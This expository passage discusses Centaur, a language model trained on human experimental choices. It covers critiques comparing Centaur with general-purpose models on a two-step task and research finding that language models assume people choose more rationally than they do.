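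The conclusion depends on how finely the demon describes the procedure. Centaur performs the same kind of calculation on every text, but different texts may activate different parts of the network, and the calculation for digits could have little in common with the one for slot machines. At a coarse enough level, everything a person does in a laboratory is also the single task of looking at a screen and pressing keys. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to settle the question, and the thought experiment does not do this. Orr and colleagues accept that Centaur may keep getting better at predicting behaviour in experiments.

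Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that ordinary language models can match Centaur without training on human choices. They let five models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, look up information about the rewards during the two-step task. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with the published figures of 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised model.

This is weak evidence against Centaur. The researchers estimated probabilities by asking the models for each decision 150 times, while Centaur's developers read them directly from the model, so the losses are not strictly comparable. More importantly, the material the models could look up included reward information about the current trial. When the researchers removed this information, the loss rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.693 for guessing between two options. Most of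 the apparent match therefore depended on the reward information.

Da Pelo and colleagues' comparison of mechanisms is more persuasive. Even when Centaur makes the same choices as people, it does so by a different process. People learn from each reward as it arrives and can hold about three or four items in mind, whereas Centaur's weights do not change during a session and the whole record remains available to it.

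Centaur's developers claim less than some of the criticism suggests. They say that a model that predicts behaviour in any field is a step towards a unified theory, and that the next task is to translate Centaur into one. Their product-ratings example is a small case of such a translation. The resulting theory was a formula with two adjustable numbers for each person, and they used Centaur to show where the earlier formula failed.

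### Expecting people to be rational

Most people who ask a language model about human behaviour use one that has not been specially trained on choices from experiments. Ryan Liu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), found that such models expect people to choose more rationally than they actually do. Yet the models inferred other people's motives much as people do.

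In one sample session from Psych-101 that illustrates the first finding, the participant chooses 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so a model in which people maximise their average winnings will predict that the participant gambles. If a researcher used such a model in place of participants, the simulated group would take the gamble too often, and an effect that depends on people's caution could disappear.

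The two findings are compatible if people also expect others to act rationally. A person who sees a participant take the 3 points might infer that the participant dislikes risk, and a language model might infer the same. Both could overlook the possibility that the participant misread the screen or always presses the same key. Agreement with human judges is then a poor test of whether an inference is correct. Evans and colleagues used this test in their doughnut experiments, and a learner that shared people's mistaken assumptions about one another would have passed it.

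It is uncertain how far this applies to models released since 2024. Training that rewards correct answers could strengthen models' expectation that people act rationally, while training on human choices, as with Centaur, should weaken it. Da Pelo and colleagues' control test provides only limited evidence about newer models. Without the reward information, GPT-5.1 predicted people's choices in the two-step task little better than guessing, which could mean that it expected people to plan too well or that it had no useful expectation.
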